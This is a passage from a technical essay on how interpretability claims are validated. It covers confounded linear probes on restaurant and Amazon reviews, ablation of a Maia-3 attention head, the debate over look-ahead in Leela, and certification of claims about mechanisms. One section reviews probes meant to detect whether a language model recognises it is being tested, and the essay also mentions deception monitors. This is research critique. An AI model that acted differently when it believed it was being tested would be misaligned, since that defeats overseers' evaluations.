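| Standard | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 | 0.938 |
| Trained on object outlines | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 | 0.990 |
| Trained on outlines, same weights at every position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 | 0.993 |

The standard probe does little better than guessing when the backgrounds are replaced. Images with pasted backgrounds can look unnatural, so part of the drop may come from the network rather than the probe. The probes trained on outlines lose less accuracy, but their accuracy is lower to begin with, and they have an advantage on the segmentation score because it resembles their training task.

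Robustness is the least informative of the three measures. For a probe direction *v* of length 1 and a change in activations Δz, it is

R = 1 − average of |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

The fraction is the absolute cosine of the angle between the probe's direction and the change. In a space with thousands of dimensions, almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular, so even a random probe would probably score close to 1. The standard probe's score of 0.938 looks excellent, but its hard accuracy is 0.551.

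### Edits that change only the nuisance

Replacing a background changes many things at once. Klein instead names one nuisance at a time and edits the text so that only that nuisance changes. The study covers four pairs of target and nuisance:

| Texts | Target | Nuisance | Edit | Pairs used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Opinion of the service | Opinion of the food | A crowd worker rewrites what the review says about the food | 86 |
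| Biographies | Surgeon or nurse | Gender | Swap pronouns, gendered nouns and first name | 1,451 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | Negation | "doesn't work" becomes "fails" | 834 |
| Amazon reviews | Negative opinion | First person | "Would recommend" becomes "I would recommend" | 736 |

A language model edited the biographies and Amazon reviews. Klein kept an edited pair only if two language models both judged that the target had stayed the same and nothing else important had changed.

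The probes read two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each setting and model, Klein trained 70 standard probes, using ten variants of three linear methods at each of seven layers. In the main experiment, target and nuisance matched in 90 per cent of the training texts. Klein then measured

nuisance sensitivity = (average change in score after a nuisance edit) / (average difference in score between the two target classes)

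The sensitivity is positive if the score moves towards the target class that was associated with the new nuisance value in training. A value of 0 means no net effect, and 1 means changing the nuisance moves the score as much as changing the target would. For the score T + *a*N, the sensitivity is *a*.

Any edit might change a score slightly, so Klein also made *placebo edits*, which replace neutral words with synonyms and leave both attributes unchanged. These typically moved scores by only 1% to 6% of the difference between classes.

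The table below gives the range of nuisance sensitivity among probes whose AUROC was statistically equivalent to the best, within a margin of 0.01:

| Target and nuisance | Best AUROC, Qwen | Sensitivity, Qwen | Sensitivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.966 | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.998 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.992 | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
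| Sentiment and first person | 0.993 | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For Qwen, rewriting only what a review says about the food moved the "service" score more than halfway to the other class, even for the least sensitive of these probes. The probes did worst on reviews that praised one aspect and criticised the other. On those reviews, the Qwen probes whose overall AUROC was within 0.01 of the best had AUROCs between 0.44 and 0.69, so some did worse than chance.

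A probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate its nuisance sensitivity. Across the four settings, the rank correlation between the two ranged from −0.61 to +0.38. Checking that the score responds to the target did not reliably reveal nuisance sensitivity either. Edits to the service comments moved the scores of the most accurate probes by 0.84 to 1.19 times the difference between classes, as they should, but the same probes' sensitivity to food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

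The restaurant figures are the most striking, but they are based on the fewest edits, and only nine Qwen probes met the strict equivalence test. The size of these figures also depends on which edits are included. Among Qwen probes close to the best, sensitivity ranged from 0.46 to 0.89 on the accepted edits and from 0.61 to 1.15 on all 210. The probes' rankings changed much less.

Agreement between the two judges was only poor to moderate. In a check against human labels, which were available only for the restaurant reviews, 94 per cent of the pairs that both judges accepted were correct, but the judges also rejected half of the correct pairs. For the Amazon reviews, two further language models rated 12 to 22 per cent of the accepted negation edits as wrong, for example because the edit had made the opinion stronger. The negation results are therefore less certain than those for gender, where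 the edits are simpler.

An appendix reports a result that does not depend on edits. The probes were trained to detect toxic online comments, and the nuisance was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people. When the two were correlated in the training data, the most accurate probes tended to rate harmless comments about these groups as more toxic than toxic comments that mentioned neither.

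### Where the nuisance comes from

In the two Amazon settings, the correlation in the probe's own training sample mattered more than the one in ordinary reviews. In Klein's data, 64 per cent of negative reviews contain a negation, compared with 30 per cent of positive ones, while first-person words are about equally common in both (66 and 68 per cent). When Klein chose training reviews so that each nuisance matched the target 90 per cent of the time, the median sensitivity of competitive probes was higher for first person (0.12 to 0.17) than for negation (0.05 to 0.06), even though negation is more strongly associated with sentiment in ordinary reviews.

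When target and nuisance were uncorrelated in the training sample, most of the effect disappeared. The average shift for the most accurate probes was no more than 0.08 in either direction for gender, negation and first person. In the restaurant reviews, however, shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled out. For Qwen, the median sensitivity was 0.07 when Klein took direction into account, but 0.25 when he ignored it. A probe trained on uncorrelated data could therefore give a fair average over many reviews and still be wrong about a particular restaurant.

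Some of this may come from the language model itself. In the restaurant setting, the direction that separates good from bad service had a cosine similarity of 0.65 to 0.83 with the direction for food. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) tested ten models on whether arguments were logically valid. When they answered without reasoning step by step, all ten were influenced by how plausible the content was. If a model mixes validity with plausibility, a probe that does the same may be an accurate readout of the model but a poor measure of whether the argument is valid. Removing plausibility from the probe could make it a better measure of validity but a worse readout of the model.

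Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, generated more than 380,000 training sentences with controlled voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They varied how strongly these concepts were correlated, for instance by changing how often a positive sentence was also about science. They scored each method by finding the probe output or sparse autoencoder feature that correlated best with each concept and averaging those correlations. Probes scored higher than sparse autoencoders unless the concepts were almost perfectly correlated. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.5, then declined.

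Mueller and colleagues' results are more reassuring than Klein's. When target and nuisance match in 90 per cent of balanced cases, their correlation is 0.8, beyond the point where Mueller's probes began to decline. But Klein also tried a 70 per cent match, a correlation of only 0.4, and near-best service probes for Qwen still had sensitivities of 0.15 to 0.54. The type of concept may explain part of the difference, because tense and topic are quite distinct, whereas opinions of food and service use many of the same words. The studies also used different measures, and a probe can correlate well with its own concept and still respond to another.

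Mueller and colleagues then increased the autoencoder feature most closely correlated with each concept and measured the effect on the other concepts. Most features predicted only one concept, yet increasing a single feature often changed several concepts. On average, the intended concept changed only 0.25 to 0.84 times as much as the other concepts combined. They measured these changes with another set of probes at the model's last layer, and checked those probes by their accuracy. If the probes mix concepts as Klein's do, some of the apparent spillover may come from the probes rather than the features.

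### Choosing a less sensitive probe

Editing texts is laborious, so Klein also tested whether a researcher could choose a better probe with nuisance labels alone. One rule picks the probe with the highest AUROC on cases where target and nuisance conflict. Another picks, among the probes within 0.01 of the best overall AUROC, the one whose score depends least on the nuisance when the target is held fixed. Klein also tried adding *nuisance-erased* probes to the candidates. These are trained after removing the directions in which activations differ with the nuisance among cases of the same target class.

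The sensitivities of the chosen Qwen probes were:

| Target and nuisance | Most accurate overall | Best on conflicting cases | Least dependent on nuisance | Best on conflicting cases, including erased probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service and food | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Occupation and gender | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Sentiment and negation | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment and first person | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

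Testing on conflicting cases helped wherever the usual choice of probe was sensitive, and it reduced AUROC by at most 0.012 on average. Adding erased probes helped more and reduced AUROC by less, at most 0.007. But the output of the best probe for service still moved a third of the way to the other class when only the food comments changed.

A high score on conflicting cases does not by itself validate a probe. Klein points out that the nuisance always has the opposite value to the target in those cases, so a probe that measured only the absence of the nuisance would rank them perfectly. The score is useful for choosing among probes that also do well on ordinary cases.

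### Scores that depend on the test

Prompt wording can also introduce a nuisance variable. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) examined probes for whether a language model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers usually build such a probe by comparing average activations on prompts that announce a test with those on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt and applied all 36 combinations to the same tasks.

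The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.9995 when the tasks differed but the wording stayed the same, and only 0.37 when the wording differed. The wording also determined whether larger models seemed more or less aware of being tested. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between score and model size ranged from −0.988 to +0.939 depending on the wording. Two earlier studies had disagreed about the sign of this relationship, and both of their results fall within that range. Differences between the models accounted for only 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores. The exact share is uncertain with only four models, but it was also small in two further model families.

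In the test set, the "testing" examples were mostly artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" examples were real requests from users. A simple classifier that used only the words in each prompt, not a model's activations, separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Any direction that tracks prompt format will therefore score well. Noël leaves open whether models can recognise tests, but concludes that these scores do not establish that they can and do not support comparisons between models.

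Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, show that correlations in the test data can also make a network seem to rely on something it never learned. They inserted a picture of a microscope lens into images of skin lesions and examined a classifier that had never seen the lens in training. As they raised the correlation between the lens and melanoma in the test images from 0.30 to 0.94, the share of importance that a probe-based method assigned to the lens rose to as much as 12 per cent. Their own method, which estimates what each concept explains once the others are taken into account, assigned it less than 1 per cent.

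The probe correctly detected the lens, which was in the image and encoded in the network's early layers, but this does not show that the classifier relied on the lens. Rane and colleagues' method is also limited, because it can only account for concepts that a researcher has thought to label.

A probe score well above chance doesn't show that a network uses the information. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) studies directions that predict when a language model will give in and change its answer. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, although the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced changed answers by 4.8 percentage points. Three models are too few to establish a general threshold. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a similar result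 for a puzzle-solving network. Many facts about Sudoku grids and mazes could be read from its activations, but removing the corresponding directions had about as much effect as removing random ones.

### When accuracy is enough

An operationalist could reply that a probe only needs to predict its label well. This reply holds if the claim is only about the label, or if someone uses the probe only to make predictions on data like the test data. For example, a website might use the "check" probe to suggest puzzles with forcing moves. If one unsuitable puzzle in ten is acceptable and the positions remain similar to those in the test, it doesn't matter how the probe gets its answers.

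A probe's test accuracy stops being a reliable guide when people use its score in situations where the target and the nuisance no longer vary together. Suppose a restaurant hires a better chef and keeps the same waiters. Reviews of the food improve, and the most accurate Qwen probe gives much higher scores for service too. The probe's AUROC was correct for the reviews it was tested on, but the owner has learned nothing about the waiters. A monitor for deception or test awareness has the same problem, since people want it to work in situations that differ from its training examples.

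The reply also does not specify what counts as a nuisance. Giving check is a nuisance under the gap rule, but under the move-type rule it is part of what the probe should detect. Researchers have to define the target before they can test for a nuisance. The same question arises in Klein's negation setting, where changing "not good" to "bad" removes a negation but may also make the opinion stronger.

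### What would settle it for forcing moves

*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), a study of models that control robots, distinguishes *weak decodability* from *strong decodability*. Weak decodability means that a probe succeeds on data like the training set. To test strong decodability, researchers change the input in a known way and check whether the same probe's output changes to match, without retraining. For example, if a mug is moved higher in the image, a probe for the mug's height should give a higher value.

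A chess researcher who adopts the gap rule could test a probe for forcing moves in a similar way. The training set would contain equal numbers of forcing checks, forcing moves without check, harmless checks and ordinary moves, so that "gives check" predicts nothing about the label. After training, the researcher would leave the probe unchanged and edit new positions:

| Edit | What should happen if the probe tracks forcing | What should happen if it tracks checks |
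|---|---|---|
| The move now gives check, but is no more forcing | Score stays the same | Score rises |
| The move is no longer forcing, but still gives check | Score falls | Score stays the same |
| Placebo: an irrelevant pawn moves | Score stays the same | Score stays the same |

If the score responds to both of the first two edits, the probe measures a mix of the concepts, and the size of each change roughly shows the proportion. The edits are easier to check in chess than in restaurant reviews, because the rules determine whether a move gives check and an engine can measure the gap before and after each edit. Litman's deletion of the enemy queen resembles the second edit, with "fork" in place of "forcing". A placebo for that experiment would delete a piece that the knight does not attack.

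The researcher would need to repeat the test for every other plausible nuisance, including captures, the strength of the move and how close it lands to the enemy king. One clear failure is enough to reject the claim that the probe measures only forcing moves. Passing every test would rule out the nuisances tested, but the probe could still depend on something nobody thought to test.

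## Does switching off a component show which concept it handles?

If removing part of a network changes its output, the network was using that part, which is more than a probe can show. But the researcher still has to describe what the part does, and that description depends on which inputs they tried. In the summer of 2026, Litman used the same ablation throughout but described one attention head in Maia-3 first as a detector of knight forks, then as a candidate for handling forcing moves, and finally as a "knight move auditor".

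The head is number 5 in the attention layer of block 5. Litman measures the effect of removing it on a move as

Δ = score without the head − score with the head

Δ is negative if the head had been promoting the move and positive if it had been holding the move back. The scores are *logits*, the raw numbers that the network converts into probabilities. If all other moves kept their scores, a Δ of −2.94 would cut a move's odds of being chosen to about one nineteenth of what they were.

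### From forks to forcing moves

The evidence for the first name was the average Δ of −2.94 for knight forks reported in the first section, far larger than for any other head in the layer. Without head 5, the fork was no longer the network's first choice in 62 of 100 positions, compared with at most 11 when any other head in the layer was removed.

These figures show that the head matters when the move is a knight fork. They don't show that it matters because the move is a fork. To test that, Litman edited the boards so that the same knight move no longer attacked the queen, the king or either. The measurement was not an ablation but the earlier one from the first section, the share of moves whose score first passed a set threshold at this layer:

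| What the knight attacks | Share passing at this layer |
|---|---|
| King and queen | 92% |
| King only | about 70% |
| Queen only | 32% |
| Neither | 6% |

Attacking the king raises the share by about 60 percentage points, and attacking the queen raises it by about 25. The fork was therefore not essential, and Litman suggested that the layer handles forcing moves.

The third row counts against that suggestion, and "gives check" fits the table better than "forcing" does. When a knight that cannot be captured attacks a queen, the opponent usually has to move the queen or lose it, so the move is forcing under the usual definition, which covers checks, captures and threats. Yet only 32 per cent of these moves passed the threshold at that layer, and another 29 per cent passed it one block later.

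Litman was more concerned that every move tested was a knight move, since part of the head's attention pattern closely matches the squares a knight can reach. The pawn-fork result described earlier (an average Δ of only +0.10) counts against both names considered so far, because a pawn fork of this kind is both a fork and a check.

The pawn test is weaker evidence against "forcing" than against "fork", because it removed only one head and Litman had proposed that the whole layer handles forcing moves. The layer's other seven heads might still handle checks by pawns. A sweep of every head in the network on 300 pawn forks found no dominant head like the one for knight forks, which leaves open whether several heads share the work.

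### The knight move auditor

Litman then sorted knight moves by whether they were good or bad and whether they attacked anything. A good move was Maia-3's first choice. A bad move ranked about tenth or lower and had a probability of at most 2 per cent. An attacking move created a new attack on a piece that was undefended or worth more than the attacker, and a quiet move created no new attack. The average values of Δ, with their standard errors, were:

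| | Quiet | Attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Good | −0.30 ± 0.03 | −0.67 ± 0.04 |
| Bad | +0.78 ± 0.06 | +0.27 ± 0.07 |

The head promoted good moves, especially attacking ones, and suppressed bad moves, especially quiet ones. Litman called the bad quiet moves "pointless" and concluded that the head's most distinctive role was to suppress them.

A further experiment tested "hollow" attacks, in which a knight attacks a piece without creating a real threat. Across 400 positions for each kind of target, the average Δ was +0.56 for queens, +0.13 for rooks, −0.01 for bishops and −0.11 for pawns. In one position where the knight's attack on the queen was a real threat, Δ was −1.13. Litman took this as evidence that the head responds to the value of the threat and not just the value of the piece.

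The new name explains more of the results than the earlier names did. But the published definitions and figures raise several problems for it that Litman does not discuss.

### Labels taken from the network's own output

The most serious problem is that "good" and "bad" depend on the same score that the ablation changes. Suppose that a move's score *S* is the sum of the head's contribution *h* and the contribution *R* of everything else:

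S = R + h

If we ignore effects on later layers, removing the head subtracts its contribution, *h*, from a move's score. Because *h* is part of the score, it tends to be positive for moves with very high scores and negative for moves with very low scores. Even a head whose contributions were random would therefore seem to promote good moves and suppress bad ones.

This effect can be large. Suppose that *h* and *R* are independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 3. Among moves with a total score of *s*, the average contribution of the head is

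average h = s × 1² / (1² + 3²) = s / 10

If good moves score 5 above average and bad moves 5 below, removing this random head gives an average Δ of −0.5 for good moves and +0.5 for bad ones. Litman's averages for good and bad moves, with quiet and attacking moves combined, are also about −0.5 and +0.5. The close match is a coincidence, since the numbers in the example are invented, but the example shows that a head could produce effects of this size without auditing anything.

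Selection probably doesn't explain the whole table. Good quiet moves and good attacking moves are both first choices, yet the head promotes the attacking ones more. Attacking first choices might have higher scores on average, which would account for some of this difference. Selection is also less likely to explain the result for knight forks, because Litman chose those moves by a rule about the board and not by the network's score.

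Repeating the experiment with each of the other heads would be one check. If many of them produced the same pattern, selection would be the likely cause. A better check would replace the label with one that the head cannot influence, such as whether a human played the move in the original game, or how Stockfish rates it. These two labels measure different things. Maia-3 imitates people, so a head that promotes popular mistakes would look helpful when judged by human moves but harmful when judged by Stockfish's ratings.

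The table also gives little reason to single out pointless moves. If move quality and attack each had a separate effect, the expected Δ for bad quiet moves would be

−0.30 + (0.27 + 0.67) = +0.64

The measured value is +0.78. If the four groups are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.1, so it could easily be chance. Two separate influences explain the figures about as well as a special mechanism for pointless moves does.

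### The missing forcing moves

Litman excluded all checks, captures, promotions and blunders from the good-and-bad comparison to avoid confounds. This makes the groups easier to compare but leaves out the moves that players most readily call forcing. The "attacking" group is described as moves that demand a response, yet it contains only threats to pieces, so the label underrepresents its construct, in the terms of the first section.

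The experiment therefore cannot rule out that the head mainly promotes forcing moves by knights. The pawn forks show only that it does not promote forcing moves by every piece. A direct test would remove head 5 when a knight gives check and attacks nothing else. Litman had suitable positions among the boards with the queen deleted, but used them to study the layer and did not report removing the head on them.

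The rules for threats are also hard to reconcile. Under the rule for attacking moves, the opponent must respond to any new knight attack on a queen or rook, since both are worth more than a knight. But the hollow attacks include knight attacks on queens and rooks that supposedly need no response. Some further condition must separate the two groups, perhaps whether the opponent can capture the knight. Without knowing that condition, a reader can't tell what "genuine threat" means in the claim that the head grades genuine threats.

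All these results come from the smallest version of Maia-3, which has 5 million parameters, set to imitate strong players. In a September 2026 paper, Litman studied the 23-million-parameter version. When it imitated players rated 2500, a head in block 5 and another in block 7 accounted for 30 per cent of the total ablation effect on knight forks. Their contributions were four to eight times as large as when the network imitated players rated 700, while an earlier head's contribution stayed roughly constant. A head's label may therefore be accurate at only some skill settings.

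### One word, two samples

The same paper measures where in the network the computation behind a move takes place. After removing each head in turn, Litman calculates an average layer number, weighted by the size of each head's effect:

centre of mass = Σ (layer × |Δ|) / Σ |Δ|

The two figures in the first section come from this measure. The extra shift towards later layers was 0.513 for knight forks of king and queen and 0.202 for Lichess puzzles tagged "fork". The 95 per cent confidence intervals (0.480 to 0.546 and 0.156 to 0.249) are far apart, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

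The samples differ as well as the definitions. The 500 knight forks come from ordinary games, whereas the 350 puzzle moves are solutions to problems selected for having a solution. Other results in the paper suggest that the type of piece also matters a great deal. Litman measured forks of king and queen by pawns, bishops and rooks too. Subtracting the shift of the best alternative move leaves roughly 0.26 to 0.32 layers for these pieces and 0.59 for knights. (The knight figure differs from 0.513 because it covers only some of the positions.) So even when the targets are the same, the results for knights and for the other pieces are quite different, and those for the other pieces are closer to the puzzle result.

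The puzzle results also make it unlikely that the shift measures how forcing a move is. Double checks and mates in one are among the most forcing moves in chess, but their extra shifts were only 0.111 and 0.154. Smothered mate, which a knight delivers, had the largest shift of any puzzle tag, at 0.300. Litman suggests that the network organises its concepts by piece more than by type of move.

Another limitation of the centre of mass is that it uses the absolute value of Δ, so a head that suppresses a move counts as much as one that promotes it. A deeper centre of mass could therefore mean that later layers do more to support forks or more to restrain them. In the study of the single head, the sign of Δ was the main evidence for calling that head an auditor. Litman leaves the role of suppressing heads to future work.

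Whether the network seems to treat a fork as a single concept also depends on the measure. In the small model, Litman found that the fork's score was close to the sum of a part for the check and a part for the attack on the queen, apart from a surplus of about 1.5 logits at the end. In the larger model, the depth shift for knight forks (0.86) was greater than the shifts for check alone (0.40) and queen attack alone (0.34) combined, which Litman describes as consistent with a fork being more than the sum of its parts. The models differ in size, so the results don't contradict each other, but a paper could report either as the answer to whether Maia-3 "has" forks.

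### Look-ahead in Leela

"Look-ahead" is a harder name to test than "fork", because people disagree about what it means. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024) requires that the chess network Leela represent later moves in the best line of play and that these representations affect the move it chooses now. Leela normally works with a search program, but the researchers studied the network alone, which chooses a move after processing the position once.

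In one puzzle, White gives check by moving a knight to g6. Black's only reply is to take the knight with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence whether it moves the knight to g6.

The researchers tested this by *activation patching*, which replaces activations rather than removing them. They took the replacements from a slightly altered board and patched one square and one layer at a time. They chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but had little effect on a weaker network. The choice of alteration matters, as the choice of a label does, because patching can reveal only information that differs between the two boards.

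At layer 10, patching the square of the player's next move (h4 in the example) reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the square of the first move and the altered square, had an average effect of only 0.55.

They then looked for heads that carry the information. One head in layer 12 often connects the square of the next move to the square of the first. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting that one connection to zero reduced the log odds by over 1.5. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A probe predicted the square of the next move with 92 per cent accuracy, compared with 15 per cent for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

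Another experiment used the kind of control that Litman's early work lacked. The researchers had found 78 heads whose attention follows the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. They blocked these heads from carrying information away from the square of the next move. When the heads matched the piece that would move there, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of puzzles. Blocking heads for the other pieces had little effect, which makes it less likely that the drop came from general damage to the network.

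Leela's output also influenced the choice of data, though less directly than Maia-3's did. The researchers kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker version failed, which limits the positions the findings cover. But the future moves treated as the right answers came from Lichess, whereas Litman used Maia-3's output to label moves "good".

### The same results without look-ahead

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, a post by a critic of the study, argues that all this evidence is also consistent with Leela having learned *multi-move patterns*. For example, Leela might have learned that a knight check on g6 often works when the king is in the corner and a rook can reach the h-file, with exceptions such as when an enemy knight guards h4. A network that relied on this pattern would need information about h4, so patching that square would damage its answer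 just as it would in a network that looked ahead.

The critic thinks the better comparison is with what chess players call calculation, which the post describes as playing out moves in the mind and evaluating the resulting position. Calculation lets a player solve a combination unlike any they have seen, which someone who relies on patterns can't do.

One of the study's researchers replied to the critic online that the two abilities form a continuum. A pattern might apply only to particular squares, to any corner of the board, or to many kinds of checkmate. The researcher placed Leela somewhere in the middle, because some of the same heads seemed to help it consider future moves in a wide range of positions. The critic still counted the broader kinds as patterns.

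The study and the critic disagree more about what counts as looking ahead than about the experiments. The study's definition includes a network that recognises multi-move patterns, provided that it represents the later moves and uses them, while the critic's definition excludes such a network. Repeating the same interventions on more puzzles would not decide between these definitions.

Later work supports parts of both positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* groups the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The head in layer 12 was most important when the opponent captured on the square where the first move landed and the player then moved elsewhere. When all three moves landed on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The layer 12 head also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. One might expect this dependence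 on puzzle type from a collection of patterns.

But the head seemed to respond to the same arrangement of squares whether it occurred in moves 1 to 3, 3 to 5 or 5 to 7 (counting both players' moves), which suggests a more general mechanism. In puzzles with two roughly equal solutions, patching a square from one line often made Leela more likely to choose the other, as if it were comparing them. The study finds signs of information about moves as far ahead as the seventh, although probes predicted that move poorly. It concludes that its results cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

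*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* shows that even if Leela does look ahead, it may not play the move it finds. The researchers collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer yielded the correct move but the final output did not. There was still evidence of look-ahead in these puzzles, as probes predicted the later move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent for solved puzzles, and patching that move's square had an unusually large effect. Selecting puzzles this way guaranteed that Leela represented the correct first move at some layer, but not that the later move would matter.

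The researchers attribute these failures to "safety priors", a learned preference for cautious play. Since they did not know how Leela represents safety, they used four of Stockfish 8's scores as proxies. They changed the activations at layer 13 to reduce the influence of the opponent's threats, as Stockfish measures them, on Leela's play. This recovered 71.7 per cent of the failed puzzles, while random changes recovered far fewer.

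The intervention is good evidence that this direction in the activations affects the answer, but weaker evidence for calling it "safety". Steering with other Stockfish scores also helped, though less, and Stockfish's threat score omits checkmate. In addition, 87.3 per cent of the failed solutions involved a sacrifice, so reluctance to give up material might also explain many of the failures. The researchers acknowledge that their scores are proxies and that Leela probably uses features that do not match them neatly.

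### What an experiment can certify

Removing the head during pawn forks immediately revealed Litman's mistake, which a probe trained only on knight forks might never have done. Supporters of the causal account of validity can point out that interventions corrected the mistake, and this is a good argument for intervening. But the intervention was the same for pawn forks as for knight forks, so the new information came from the choice of moves. Litman could make that choice only because the concept of a fork includes pawn forks.

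He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, give a mathematical account of when an experiment can establish a claim about how a network works. They consider every mechanism that would make the claim false and ask how easily experiments could distinguish the actual mechanism from the closest of these. The answer is a quantity *D*\*, the information gained per trial under the best available choice of experiments. If *D*\* is zero, no number of trials can establish the claim. Otherwise, a test with error probability α that is sure to confirm a true claim needs, on average, at least

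log(1/α) / D*

trials. For α = 0.05, the logarithm is about 3, so a *D*\* of 0.01 would require at least 300 trials.

Litman's first result shows why *D*\* matters. Suppose one hypothesis is that the head promotes forks by any piece, and another is that it promotes only knight forks. Both predict the same result for every knight fork. An experiment limited to knight forks therefore has a *D*\* of zero for this question, even with thousands more positions.

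Pawn forks separate the hypotheses almost immediately. One predicts an average Δ near −2.94 and the other predicts about 0. If the individual values follow a normal distribution with the standard deviation that Litman found for knights, 1.27, then

D* = 2.94² / (2 × 1.27²) ≈ 2.7

and the minimum is little more than one trial on average. Real data would not fit these assumptions exactly, but a handful of pawn forks could have revealed what no number of knight forks would.

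He and colleagues also tested their approach on seven language models with between 0.4 and 7.6 billion parameters. A typical claim was that one or two attention heads are enough to carry the answer to a certain kind of question. To test it, they copied those heads' outputs from a prompt with a different answer and checked whether the model now preferred that answer. They wrote down the claims, the candidate sets of heads and the expected number of trials before starting the live tests. They certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions each, and the number of interventions fell within the predicted range in 89 per cent of cases.

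The amount of testing needed depends on the logic of the claim. A researcher can show that some pair of heads is enough by finding one, but showing that no pair is enough requires ruling out every pair, which took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions per model. Litman's statement that head 5 acts exclusively on knight moves is also a claim about every alternative, but the published figures for other pieces cover only pawn forks, so they support a much narrower statement.

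The paper also shows why small samples are risky when a result is close to a threshold. When He and colleagues judged claims directly from estimates based on 100 prompts, they accepted 38 per cent of claims that were false by half a percentage point. With 2,000 prompts, they still accepted 16 per cent. Their own method accepted none of these false claims in 3,600 tests on language models.

These guarantees apply only to the claim as written. Three related models recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9 per cent accuracy, but the smallest sufficient set contained two heads in one model and three in each of the others. The method can certify these set sizes for the prompts tested, but not that the heads handle "factual recall", because that depends on whether questions about capitals represent it well enough.

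### Settling a dispute over a name

Three descriptions of the Maia-3 head remain plausible. The head might strengthen whatever knight moves the network already favours, promote forcing knight moves in particular, or score knight moves by how good they are and suppress pointless ones. To compare these descriptions, a researcher would first define "good", "forcing" and "pointless" without using Maia-3's scores, and record what each description predicts.

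One test would use a knight check that achieves nothing. If head 5 promotes forcing moves, removing it should lower the move's score, but if it suppresses pointless moves, the score should rise. Another test would use a strong quiet knight move that Maia-3 ranks low. If head 5 grades moves by merit, removing it should lower the move's score, but if it reinforces the network's existing ranking, the score should rise. The researcher would also need to run both tests on other heads to see whether head 5 is unusual.

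The method in *Chessformer* could provide different evidence, because it traces each learned feature's activity to particular squares. A feature that was active on the attacked pieces as well as on the square where the knight lands would be more likely to concern the threat than the knight's movement. Litman tried to get the trained features for this purpose but had not succeeded when writing about the head.

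The critic of the look-ahead study also proposed training a network to predict both the best move and whether the position contains a forced checkmate. One tactical theme would be left out of the checkmate examples but kept in the examples of best moves. The network should still predict checkmates with that theme if it can follow its own predicted moves and judge the final position, but should fail if it has only learned patterns.

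The critic expected the network to fail. The researcher from the original study expected it to succeed if the theme was narrow, but was unsure about a broad one such as every checkmate along the king's home row. They therefore made opposite predictions for narrow themes, and both could accept the result. The experiment would require a new network, so its result might not apply to Leela. They would also have to agree in advance on how many correct predictions would count as look-ahead, because the network might succeed on only some of the positions.

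## Do the labels match what people mean?

In most of the chess studies described so far, the researchers who wrote a labelling rule also judged whether it fit its name. They know best whether the program does what they intended. For example, only McGrath and colleagues can say for certain whether the odd definition of doubled pawns is a mistake in the paper or in the code. But researchers have no special authority over how other people use a word, and the claim "this network represents forcing moves" depends on what chess players mean by "forcing moves".

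Somebody else therefore has to check the label, and each kind of checker can establish different things:

| Who checks | What they can establish | What they cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| The rule's author | The program applies the intended rule | Other people use the word in the same way |
| Experts | The labels agree with trained usage, including cases a beginner would miss | The label fits ideas beyond the experts' own skill |
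| Ordinary annotators | Different readers of a definition reach the same answers | The definition suits specialist cases |
| A language model | Millions of labels fit a written definition, if people have checked a sample | Its own accuracy |

None of them can tell what the network computes, so their approval bears only on the match between the label and the concept.

### Three players and a stronger network

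*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* describes one of the few attempts to have chess players rate a network's features. The researchers broke down the computation of a 15-layer version of Leela into sparse features, using transcoders and a related method for attention layers. In a blind comparison, three players scored these features and some of the network's individual neurons from 1 to 5. One score was for consistency, or how far a feature's activity seemed to follow a single pattern, and the other was for the pattern's complexity. The averages were:

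| | Consistency | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Attention features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
| Individual neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

The features were clearly easier to make sense of than the neurons. The scores are weaker evidence that any feature has the right name, because two raters can both give a feature a 5 for consistency while having different patterns in mind.

The paper reports neither the agreement between the players nor the number of features they rated. An average of 4.15 could come from three similar scores or from two players averaging 5 and one averaging 2.45. The spread matters because the players had ratings above 2100, 2000 and 1000, and a player rated 2000 would beat one rated 1000 in nearly every game. If only the weakest player saw no pattern, the pattern may take skill to recognise, whereas disagreements scattered among the players may mean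 that the scores are noisy.

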